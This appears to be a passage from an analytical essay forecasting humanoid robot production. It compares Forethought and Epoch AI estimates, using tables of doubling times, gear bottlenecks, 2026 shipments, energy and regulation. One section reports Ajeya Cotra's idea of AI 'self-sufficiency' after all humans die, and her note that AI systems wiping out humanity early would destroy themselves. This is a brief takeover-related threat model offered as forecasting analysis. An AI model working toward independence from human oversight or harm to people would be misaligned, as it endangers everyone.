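| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |

In every row but the first, each doubling makes the next one faster, so the loop has crossed the self-sustaining threshold. The last row is hard to believe, because a month-long test of a new sensor can't improve robots that double every 17 hours. The costs of factories and other machines would also have to fall. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment with a less favourable learning curve could slow all the others.

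### What factories and gears allow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI ask how many robots the world could make if a leap in robots' abilities created enormous demand. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
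|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend for humanoids. Doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work.

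They looked at wars to see how much a surge in demand can speed up production. The last column is the growth factor after the shock divided by the growth factor before it.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
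| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

In their scenario, humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is doubling every nine months, a growth factor of 2.5 a year. A shock then multiplies that factor by 1.4 to 2.2, a range they take from the cases they consider most comparable, which raises it to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years at that rate would bring production to between 9 million and 34 million a year, which they give as roughly 10 to 30 million.

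Their study of factories and parts suggests somewhat lower numbers. In China, a company in a hurry could build a factory in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant took 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production. A new plant takes more than two years in most Western countries, but an American car factory can convert to a new product in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

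The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which trade some of a motor's speed for enough force to move a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. The supply of cycloidal reducers, a second type, sets the same limit. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, or more. But reducer factories don't need clean rooms as chip factories do, and Denain and Rivière think a sudden surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

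The next table gives their estimates of yearly production rates at the end of 2030, if the shock comes at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | More than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

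### Do the two studies disagree?

Denain and Rivière's numbers imply faster doubling than Forethought's, though they are lower than the phrase "industrial explosion" suggests. Going from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 takes 9.3 doublings, or about one every seven months. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, even with AI in charge.

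The estimates differ because they measure different things. A small industry can double quickly by taking motors, metal and workers from the rest of the economy. Forethought estimates how fast the entire stock of machines could reproduce, including the suppliers' machines. It also counts all robots in existence, while Denain and Rivière mostly count how many are made each year. The two analyses largely agree about the first few years, since Forethought also expects that making millions of humanoids would take years.

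Forethought differs from Denain and Rivière on how easily one kind of capital can replace another. Its calculations assume that a dollar of capital can make any other kind. Denain and Rivière count parts, and find that the world makes enough planetary reducers for only 500,000 humanoids, but enough cameras for vastly more. Counting parts is more reliable for the next few years because it identifies what would run out, but it is less useful for the 2030s, when gear makers would have had time to expand.

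Combining the two gives a rough timeline. If humanoid production rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the world would then have about 7 million humanoids. Reaching a billion would take about seven more doublings, which is seven years at one doubling a year, or about four if costs halve with every three doublings. So even if robots could do most physical work at the end of 2027, which is only an assumption, there would not be a billion of them until the mid-2030s.

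Such growth would far exceed most expectations for the economy. In a podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discuss a forecast of 10% growth a year by 2035, a rate that doubles an economy in about seven years. They expect economists to think the forecast insanely high and AI researchers to think it insanely low.

### Humanoid production in 2026

If humanoid production doubles every six months, it will rise from 16,000 robots in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure for 2025, so comparing this projection with the firm's later counts would be fairly consistent, although those counts cover shipments, not production.

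Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports over 16,000 more in the third quarter. To reach 64,000 for the year, manufacturers would have to ship another 26,000 in the last three months. If they only match the third quarter, the total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which is equivalent to doubling about every seven months.

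The difference between six months and seven is smaller than the uncertainty about the starting point. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites Omdia's count of about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide that year. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Chinese makers shipped 14,400, roughly 80% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 18,000. Two doublings would bring these totals to 52,000 or 72,000.

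Manufacturers disagree about which robots count as humanoid. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots that have wheels instead of legs.

How buyers use the robots matters more for the argument. In the first half of 2026, 33.6% went to entertainment and 27% to research and data collection, according to El Diario Web's summary of Counterpoint's figures. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm, Smart Analytics Global, which puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, though "commercial" may well include performances and reception work. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve or guide customers, ITHome reports, while factory and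 warehouse robots were still mostly at the proof-of-concept stage.

The rapid growth therefore shows that manufacturers can expand production, but demand for robot performers could level off long before reaching millions a year. Industry forecasts are well below Denain and Rivière's demand-shock scenario. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts about half a million.

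### Would materials or energy run out?

The amount of material needed would not by itself stop robots from becoming very numerous. At 35 kg each, typical of Roland Berger's entry-level models, a billion robots would weigh 35 million tonnes, slightly more than the wiring the world makes each year. Heavier robots would need more material, but the amount would still be modest if spread over several years. Some materials are harder to replace, such as the very pure quartz that chipmakers need. New mines also require capital. The US mining industry had about $2.0 trillion of capital in 2022, over a third as much as manufacturing, and Forethought's first calculation leaves out mining capital.

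Forethought expects energy to be the final limit. It imagines using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth to run humanoids as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. That would be enough for 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 per person. A billion such robots would need 100 gigawatts, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors, plus the energy to make them. The Earth therefore has enough energy for the first billion, but the time it takes to build power stations could slow their production.

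### The last tasks that need people

A more serious objection is that robots may do nearly all of a job and still need people for the rest. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, predicts that companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the remainder, such as crawling under a house to connect a cable or fixing a machine at one particular mine in Chile.

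Still needing people for some of the work would limit how far production could grow more than how fast it could start growing. If people have to do only 1% of the work, the same workforce can support 100 times as much output, or 6.6 doublings. At 5%, it can support 20 times as much, or 4.3 doublings. The actual limit would be lower because people with the right skills aren't always in the right place, but an industrial explosion could go a long way while still needing people.

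Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. She says the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power stations, chips and buildings they depend on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. As materials ran short or the environment changed, they would have to invent replacements. Cotra is interested in this milestone partly because AI systems that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

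Cotra thinks AI could be self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to be within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough AI, while Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially in their hands, durability and repair costs.

Robots multiply more slowly if they wear out quickly. Suppose the number of robots would double every year if none broke. If robots last three years on average, a third of the fleet breaks each year, and the doubling time rises to 1.9 years. If they last less than about 17 months, the fleet shrinks. At today's prices, a robot that breaks within weeks could be useful for research, but it couldn't be part of an industrial explosion.

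Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is convincing for chip factories, where the rewards are enormous, but less so for the many small suppliers whose work is essential yet not very profitable to automate.

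A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, separates three milestones that forecasters often confuse. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Self-sufficiency requires only adequacy, but in every sector that AI production depends on. A self-sufficient system might be very slow, so its existence would not by itself mean that the number of robots could double in a year.

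### Regulation

Governments could slow this down by refusing permits for factories, mines or power plants, or by restricting where robots may work. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks together would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology was ready. AI companies are already automating their own research, and they could buy or replace suppliers that moved too slowly. Lee says "these things always take longer than you think they will". He has watched delivery robots and driverless cars spread slowly even after they worked.

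Cotra's argument is strongest for chip design and AI research, which face relatively little regulation. But her definition of self-sufficiency includes mines and power plants, which usually need permits and often face local opposition. Forethought expects countries to compete for the economic and military advantages of a large robot workforce, and a government that feared falling behind might approve projects faster. Most humanoid makers are in China, where new factories already take less than half as long to build as in most Western countries, so the first few doublings may depend mainly on what the Chinese government allows.
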